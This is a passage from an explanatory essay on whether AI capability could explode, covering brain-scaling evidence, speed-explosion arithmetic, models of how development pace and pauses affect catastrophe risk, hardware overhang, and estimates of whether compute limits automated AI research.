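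Primates can add neurons with a smaller increase in brain size than rodents need. According to *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), a tenfold increase in neurons makes a primate brain 10 or 11 times as large, but a rodent brain 35 times as large. Humans have the largest primate brains, with about three times as many neurons as gorillas or orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy keeps other apes from having more neurons, and that human ancestors overcame this limit.

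Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the well-known estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from only four men. Their brains are consistent with an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and got a range of 61 to 73 billion. Even at 61 billion, humans would have about twice as many neurons as the other great apes, if the ape counts are right.

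If an ordinary primate brain with two or three times the usual number of neurons can do science, there is no obvious reason for ability to stop rising at exactly that number. But neuron counts don't measure intelligence, so nobody can tell from them how much ability a further doubling would add.

### From apes to humans

Human ancestors gained those extra neurons quickly. Their brains were roughly the size of a chimpanzee's about 2.5 million years ago and have since tripled in size. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes most of the increase to fast foetal brain growth continuing into infancy, after changes in the activity of a few regulators.

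In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses this history to argue that intelligence can go much higher. The opposing view, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", is that each further gain in ability takes exponentially more effort. Suppose the return on effort is the natural logarithm of the effort. A million units of effort then return about 14 units. Reinvesting those 14 adds only about 0.00001 to the return, so an AI working to improve itself would stall almost at once.

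Each gain in intelligence doesn't seem to have been much harder for evolution than the last. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Since then, people have developed farming, science and computers without being able to redesign their own brains, whereas AI could redesign itself. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that this version of the argument is "incredibly oversimplified".

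One reply, from Katja Grace, is that shared knowledge made more of a difference than individual brainpower. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gathers evidence for this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In one experiment he discusses, children aged about two and a half did no better than chimpanzees on most problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. Adults can also struggle to survive without the right knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people knew how to find food and prepare it safely.

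In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at it. But AI developers aim for useful abilities from the start, so they should find most of the easy improvements along the way and make steadier progress.

Both replies weaken Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump, because a modest change in the brain may have had enormous effects only by letting culture accumulate. Neither shows that human intelligence is near the upper limit. If people owe most of their power to shared knowledge, an individual brain is a weaker thinker than human achievements suggest. AI models also learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they don't have to build a culture from nothing.

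### AI against the best humans in 2026

The results of 2026 are more direct evidence than any of these comparisons. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In December, another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

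The most telling case may be the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra. A counterexample found with an AI model showed that it is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Generations of mathematicians could have recognised the answer but never found it, so they were clearly not at the limit of what a mind can discover. But people can follow these results once they have them, so they are not evidence that AI has ideas beyond human understanding.

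AI is less impressive on questions that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Google researchers collected 544 such questions, starting from ones that some AI model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to answer both the question and slightly altered versions of it correctly on every try.

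Small random slips could produce a drop of that size, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get five independent tries all correct only 86 per cent of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 per cent of them, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. The exam also favours people, because its designers looked for questions that models fail. The results show that today's AI has weaknesses that most people do not, but they don't show that people see or reason as well as any mind could.

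### The limit in different domains

How close people are to the limit depends on the task. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but they are well short of the limit in chess and in mathematics where an answer can be checked once found, because a mind that searches more possibilities, or searches them more cleverly, finds things people miss.

People are still more reliable than AI at everyday perception, and evolution had far longer to improve our sight than our ability to do algebra. But bats can find their way by echo, which people do poorly.

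Kelly's scepticism is most convincing for experimental science. No mind could work out how cells age just by reading the existing papers, because the necessary data do not exist yet. A cleverer scientist could choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but would still have to run some.

There is least evidence about how close people are to the upper limit in governing a country or planning a war, because nobody can replay events to find out whether a better decision was possible. An AI could be dangerous without being better than people at all of these things. It could misread pictures and still find flaws in software that no human expert had noticed.

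## Models of how speed changes the chance of catastrophe

An AI no cleverer than a human engineer could still cause abrupt change if its job was to design faster computers. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff explained why in 1985, and Yudkowsky condensed the argument into a few lines in 1996. For decades, computing speed had doubled about every two years, with people doing the research. Suppose AI systems take over that research and run on the computers they design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of thinking in one year, the next in six months and the next in three. The total time in years is

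2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

All the doublings, however many there are, fit into four years. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls this a speed explosion and finds it the most compelling argument for a technological "singularity", a point at which progress becomes infinitely fast. The philosopher David Chalmers had analysed the idea in 2010, along with an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a more intelligent successor. Chalmers also considered what might prevent either, including diminishing returns, disasters and people choosing not to go ahead. Hutter agrees with Chalmers that this choice is the most likely obstacle, and expects physics to rule out infinite speed in any case.

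### Factory time

The four-year total counts only thinking time. Suppose that each new generation of computers also needs half a year in the factory, however fast its designers think. The doublings then take 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.625 years, and get ever closer to half a year. The first ten take about nine years and the first twenty about 14. After that, speed doubles about every six months. This growth is exponential, four times as fast as when people did the research, and speed never becomes infinite.

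The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) proves a general version of this result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He defines the generation time as the time from one AI to the successor it helps to build. Progress can become infinite by a fixed date only if two conditions hold. Generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the total gains from those generations must exceed any limit. If generation times have a minimum, however short, the first condition fails, and larger gains per generation cannot make up for it.

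This requirement is often implicit in economists' models. In a common version, an AI's ability A improves at a rate proportional to A raised to some power r. If r is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite at a definite date, because the equation lets every tiny improvement speed up the next one immediately. With r equal to 2 and generations of fixed length, ability grows extraordinarily fast but stays finite at every date. So a rising growth rate is not evidence of an approaching singularity. An AI's ability could grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on, without ever becoming infinite.

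Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord suggests that growth may speed up as AI takes over the research, then settle into fast exponential growth and eventually level off. This could still be dangerous, because even a tenfold speedup in research would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into each year.

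The economist Robin Hanson, whom Hutter quotes, argues that growth has jumped like this before. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thinks that superhuman AI could bring doublings every month or even week. The past jumps show that growth rates can change enormously, but two are too few to predict the size of a third.

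### Faster is not the same as more intelligent

Hutter also points out that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. If a computer simulating a society sped up everything, the people and their surroundings alike, nobody inside would notice any difference. Outside observers would see the same events happen sooner, and they could record them and watch in slow motion as long as their equipment kept up.

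If the people sped up and nothing else did, they would have more time to think between observations. Their decisions should improve, though there is probably a limit to how much anyone can work out from the same information. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes a similar point from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

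Unlike the dog, a chess program has a method for turning extra time into better moves. It can look further ahead, and with unlimited time it would play perfectly. Higher speed also lets a language model that reasons before it answers do more reasoning before a deadline. Hutter accepts that this makes the boundary between speed and intelligence hard to draw. How much a system gains from speed depends on its method and on whether the task requires new information.

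### Amdahl's law

New information often means waiting, for a cell culture to grow or a prototype to arrive. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine, gives the effect of such waiting. Let w be the share of a project's original time that goes on waiting, and suppose that everything else becomes s times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

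1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

A project might take 100 weeks, 10 of them spent waiting for physical processes. Thinking 1,000 times as fast would cut the other 90 weeks to about 15 hours, but the 10 weeks of waiting would remain, so the whole project would go only 9.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than 10 times as fast.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
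|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

In the factory example, the first generation of computers takes 2.5 years, of which half a year, or 20 per cent, is factory time. As designers think faster, the generation time falls towards half a year, so the speed-up is limited to a factor of five.

The law assumes that the waiting stays the same, so it underestimates the speedup if faster thinkers also plan better. They might replace some experiments with simulations or run several at once. But Epoch AI's *Will parallelization limits delay an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the possibility that even millions of AI researchers would be held back by the difficulty of splitting up a problem and combining the results. AI companies' own records can help settle whether they now spend much of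 their time waiting for compute.

### When danger depends on the level of technology

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how the pace of progress affects total risk, starting with the case where all hazard is state hazard. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard at that level. The cumulative hazard X is the sum of the hazard over all future time, and the chance that no catastrophe ever happens is e⁻ˣ.

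Technology passes through each level once, and the time it spends there is the size of the step divided by the rate of advance. This allows Trammell and Aschenbrenner to add up the hazard over levels of technology rather than over time:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

If technology advances twice as fast at every level, the cumulative hazard, X, falls by half. The probability of catastrophe falls by a smaller proportion, especially when it is high. For example, a 75 per cent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and halving that hazard lowers the chance to 50 per cent.

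This works only if X is finite, which requires technology to become safe enough eventually. If hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary burst of progress cannot prevent it. Stopping progress permanently doesn't help in this model either, because people then live with the same hazard for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to its condition in 1924. The hazard might have been much lower then, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the next century. If this were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

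Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect safety to improve. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they will give up more consumption to stay safe. Hazard might therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have. Faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. But this assumes that governments weigh safety against consumption sensibly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that real policy falls far short of that.

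The result also assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together, including vaccines, detection systems and laws. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection instead depends only on time. Hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a protection factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2, and there is a 14 per cent chance that no catastrophe ever happens. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster progress makes catastrophe certain in this example because protection does not speed up with technology.

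### When danger comes from each advance

Slides that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) presented to economists give two examples of step hazard: the work of an advanced virology laboratory, and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. The economist Charles Jones compares such steps to Russian roulette, where the risk depends on how many times the player pulls the trigger, not on how quickly. Slowing down therefore doesn't change the risk unless it prevents some of the steps from ever happening.

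Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both kinds of hazard in one formula by letting hazard rise with the pace of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the pace at every level then multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(ζ − 1). The table shows how this would change a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| Value of ζ | Cumulative hazard after doubling the pace | Chance of catastrophe, starting from 20% |
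|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state hazard) | Half | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as much | 15% |
| 1 (pace makes no difference) | The same | 20% |
| 2 | Twice as much | 36% |

Hazard might rise faster than pace if running several risky projects at once overwhelmed the people checking them. But it might rise more slowly if one precaution covered many projects, as testing wastewater for new diseases protects against an accident at any laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that if people take more precautions when danger is greater, faster progress can lower the total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1.

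In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took this to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. That doesn't follow, because the safest rate could be positive and still lower than today's.

Suppose that at today's pace the cumulative state hazard is 0.05 and the cumulative step hazard is 0.20, and that ζ is 2 for the step hazard. Halving the pace would double the state hazard to 0.10 and halve the step hazard to 0.10, so the total would fall from 0.25 to 0.20. Halving the pace again would bring the total back to 0.25. The safest pace in this example is half of today's. If the two starting figures were swapped, the safest pace would be twice today's.

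*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the safety gained by delaying superintelligence with the dangers of the delay. It guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, it puts the risk of such a catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 0.001 per cent a year, and the risk from natural disasters lower still. If these were the only other dangers, delay would clearly be worthwhile.

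The essay's strongest reason for hurrying is that other new technologies, such as engineered viruses, might prove much more dangerous while people wait for an AI that could help control them. All of these figures are personal judgements, but the gap between one percentage point and 0.001 is so large that safety research could be hundreds of times less productive than the author supposes and still outweigh the risk of nuclear war.

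### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) combines these pieces in a model of two rival countries. It follows them from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months throughout. At full speed, half of it goes to improving AI, 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The pace of improvement depends on how useful current AI models are for research, multiplied by the square root of the compute that research receives. The AI models become ten times as useful along the way, so the leading country takes about 15 months to cover the first half and only three to cover the second.

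Gan's hazard equation adds state hazard to step hazard. Safety knowledge, which builds up over calendar time, reduces both. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level by about 64 per cent.

Gan's model assumes that the leading country has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed, with each kind of hazard contributing half of the cumulative total. Gan took the 75 per cent figure, the 18-month duration and the time a rival would need to catch up from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The inputs are illustrative, as Gan says, and the model cannot show how dangerous AI is.

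In Gan's model, the benefit of pausing depends heavily on whether the danger ends in both countries as soon as one of them reaches the final stage. Gan first assumes that it does, perhaps because the winner steps in to protect everyone. The chance of catastrophe is then 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, and 7 per cent if they do so for 24 months. If each country instead remains dangerous until it has finished its own development, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

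It also depends on how much safety researchers achieve. Gan (2026) points out in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. In the paper's scenario, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times. This would take about 17 months with all compute going to safety. Development as a whole has to finish within 30 months, or a rival could catch up. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings alone would take 34 months.

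A joint pause also creates a chance to cheat. The trailing country starts six months behind, but it would initially need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because about 81 per cent of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

That year is the leader's response window, and it shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding compute. A country that secretly restarted its research after 12 months of pause would need 8.61 months to catch up. After 24 months it would need 5.74 months, even though the gap in ability would be the same. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would find it in time at the start of the pause but not a year later.

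Gan calculates when the agreement would break down. Inspections have to make cheating unprofitable without costing either country more than it gains from the pause. With the payoffs and costs that Gan assumes, this is possible only until month 18.9, after which the trailing country would need less than 6.89 months to catch up. Halving the cost of inspections would extend the limit to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start. The calculation counts falling behind temporarily as a serious defeat. Yet in the same model, a leader who ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule after a 36-month pause would still reach the final stage first, so cheating is less of a threat than the calculation implies if only the final result matters.

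### Hardware overhang

Growing compute also supports an argument against pausing at all. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a five-year worldwide ban on improving AI. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train far larger models as soon as it ended. At Gan's rate of growth, five years would bring ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much compute. AI might then make several years' progress almost at once, leaving researchers little time to study the systems in between. On this view, it is safer to keep AI close to the limit of the available hardware so that it improves gradually.

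Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an AI using much of the world's compute might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, after which the same hardware could run a thousand AIs that think far faster than people. Racing ahead would then produce the jump it was meant to prevent. An overhang can also appear without such inventions or any pause, because training a model can take much more hardware than running it. When training ends, that hardware is free to run many copies.

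They also doubt that building more capable AI as early as possible teaches people how to make it safe. By their account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then later rushed to build much more hardware, which would enlarge any overhang. This casts doubt on Altman's reasons but doesn't refute the argument. The point about training is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

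A researcher at AI Impacts looked for similar cases in other technologies. He or she examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend that was interrupted by an outside event and then caught up rapidly thanks to better components, but found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but it also produced the jet engine. Once drivers could get jet engines, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it did not quite return to the earlier trend. Optical cables showed the expected pattern more clearly, but their pause had a technical cause, since engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation would work.

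In a discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The treaties limited warships while aircraft continued to improve. By the commenter's count, the United States increased its aircraft carrier strength about eightfold during the Second World War. The researcher looked into the case but found no tonnage figures accurate to within a factor of two. The size of a navy also depends mainly on whether a country expects to fight, so the war could explain the increase.

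AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When scientists ended their temporary halt to some genetic engineering experiments in 1975, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field that looks likely to face restrictions, and they may be slow to return. AI Impacts therefore thinks AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one after a pause, though it still considers an overhang plausible.

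The search is only moderate evidence, because very few technologies have been stopped from outside and then allowed to resume. A reader of the AI Impacts article added that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper.

How much cheaper computing would get depends on who would still be buying chips. AI developers are among the largest customers, so a ban could slow how fast hardware improves. That would make an overhang smaller and, in Gan's model, make the response window shrink more slowly. But a pause of the kind Gan describes stops only the research that makes AI more capable. Companies would still need chips for their customers and for safety research, and could switch those chips back to training when the pause ended.

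## Company records on whether compute holds AI research back

During a pause, chips would pile up while research stood still. Automating AI research could instead make the research workforce grow faster than the supply of chips, because a company might gain millions of AI researchers within months, while new data centres take years to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI became as good as expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's machines could do the work of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate is based on those machines generating about 10 trillion tokens a day, and on an AI model writing about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that might take a person a working day.

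All these researchers would need chips to test their ideas. If they could make fast progress with the chips they had, they might set off a software intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration caused by AI improving AI software without more or better chips. Otherwise, most of them would be waiting to use the chips.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If a company responds by using 2 per cent more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. If it uses 0.5 per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5.

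The same number determines what happens when one input grows and the other doesn't. In the usual model, research output Y depends on compute K and labour L, here with equal weights:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity.

If a company starts with one unit each of compute and labour, then increases labour 100-fold, an elasticity of 2 raises output 30-fold. As the elasticity approaches 1, the increase approaches tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would never quite double, however many researchers the company added. When the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the scarce input, compute, limits output. An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time waiting for compute.

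### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research. They collected staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. Under that assumption, they could estimate the elasticity from how much the companies increased compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

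The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and employees was 2.58. At that value, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to compute prices. People and compute would be good substitutes, so AI systems doing research could speed up progress a great deal on existing chips, unless new ideas became too hard to find.

But researchers may learn little from small experiments. If they have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, progress depends on how many of those experiments a company can run. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this by adding the size of training runs to their calculation, the elasticity fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra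 experiments.

Both answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that compute can replace researchers' work. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If compute is measured in experiments, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not manage without it.

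The second estimate rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although it is one of the two inputs they are studying. They admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has a different problem, because it changed when they added the size of training runs to the model, which should not have happened if the simpler model were right.

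### Davidson's case for a weak bottleneck

A few months earlier, Tom Davidson had argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute would hold research back less than sceptics think. Sceptics often borrow an elasticity from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI progress to about six times its present pace, however many brilliant AI researchers a company could run. Davidson's figures show how sensitive this ceiling is to the elasticity:

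| Elasticity | Fastest possible progress with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's pace |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No ceiling |

Davidson thinks the true value probably lies between 0.83 and 1. Company records are far too imprecise to test this. Whitfill and Wu's estimates have standard errors (a measure of how much they could vary by chance) of 0.34 and 0.18, so even with the right model, this much data wouldn't be enough to distinguish a ceiling of 32 from one of 1,000.

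Davidson's best argument is that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Studies of elasticity typically cover cases in which the ratio of workers to machines varies by about a factor of two. An AI company would increase its research labour thousands of times over, and the new researchers might also be cleverer and faster. Eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at a company became as good as its best researcher, and their median guess was six times as fast.

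Better algorithms also let experiments need less compute. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a company can run twice as many experiments on models like it. This may not help if only experiments near the frontier count, because the frontier moves too. But over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, and algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that such experiments aren't indispensable. They may still be important, since the number of AI researchers was rising at the same time and may have made up for the shortage.

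Davidson also thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible. This claim is much weaker because it relies partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, which none of them has had.

### Epoch's doubts

Some of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from larger training runs. Anson Ho makes this argument in an Epoch AI newsletter, using an experiment that compared the LSTM, an older kind of network, with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models. In training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same performance. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times less, and extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. A company that adopted the transformer once and then trained larger and larger models would therefore seem to be improving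 its software every year.

Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which ideas are worth keeping. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory in language models. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where it hardly helped, but it became crucial as models grew.

If much of the past improvement depended on scale, millions of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would progress more slowly than the historical record implies. Ho is cautious about this conclusion because the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and because better training data, which may depend less on scale, probably also explains a large part of the improvement.

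Ho leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck on AI research and Davidson towards the view that it is a weak one, but their forecasts overlap. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute could happen within a year on fixed hardware. Ho puts the chance of a jump of that size at about 15 per cent.

Companies with few chips offer a rough test of whether compute holds AI research back. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, many of them from companies like these, trail the best closed models by only four months. This suggests that a company can do a lot with little compute, at least when it is following a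 leader. A follower needs fewer experiments than a company at the frontier because it can train its models on the leader's outputs and already knows which ideas worked.

### Returns to research effort

Even with enough compute, progress could slow because researchers find the easy improvements first. The returns to research effort, r, measure how much AI software improves as research accumulates. If doubling the total research ever done doubles the software's efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1.

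Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI, which have central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures and calculate that each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling would take 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

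The length of this run-up depends heavily on r. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years if r were 1.2, and about nine months if it were 1.9. In two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval includes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research effort, and the data come from years when compute was growing fast, which probably makes the estimates of r too high.

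These figures also leave out compute for experiments. If people and compute combine with an elasticity of 1, only labour's share of the return counts in the loop, because the number of chips stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, based on company spending, which cuts every estimate to a third of its value, below 1. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests a share of 45 per cent instead, as Kwa (2026) reports, which gives a range from 0.66 to just over 1. The choice of share, which nobody has measured well, is therefore enough to change a tenfold acceleration into a slowdown.

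Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow the loop:

- Diminishing returns, made worse when many researchers duplicate each other's work.
- Shortages of compute and data. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace after 2028, although AI can learn mathematics and coding from its own attempts, because a computer can check them.
- Research tasks that prove hard to automate. Nobody has good data on which these will be.
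- Processes that take a long time, above all training runs, which can last three months or more.

The last of these makes it hard to fit a year's progress into five weeks, because such a training run takes more than twice that long. Companies would have to keep improving models they had already trained, or learn to train new ones much faster. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach could go.

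Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of improvement that are combined in r. AI must become able to do more kinds of research task, and it must also get more done per chip. Without the second improvement, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks with no more researchers. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both are above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, with wide margins of error, and gets an explosion in 49 per cent of simulations. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so an explosion would be less likely if experiments were a serious bottleneck.

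### Measuring AI and the companies that build it

The evaluation group METR tests AI models on tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast but getting harder to measure.

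The time horizon measures how hard a task AI can do, not how long AI takes to do it. A model might finish in minutes a task that takes a person 20 hours. Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and models did less well on METR's new tests of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding which experiments to run on scarce chips takes this kind of judgement. The trend also can't show how much compute contributed, because compute was growing throughout.

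Companies' own figures are more direct evidence. Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, with people supervising only at a high level, up from about 1 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and the share of work AI leads doesn't measure how much faster research progresses. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, though in practice AI also helps with much of the rest.

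Anthropic also reported that its staff produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, calculates that this would make researchers about 2.8 times as productive if they used to spend half their time coding. Research also needs compute, and if compute's share is 45 per cent, as Greenblatt has it, the overall pace of research would rise only 1.77-fold. To double the pace, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive. Kwa notes that AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and that people may now write code that is barely worth having.

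Surveys are even less reliable. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. METR (2026) found that another Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

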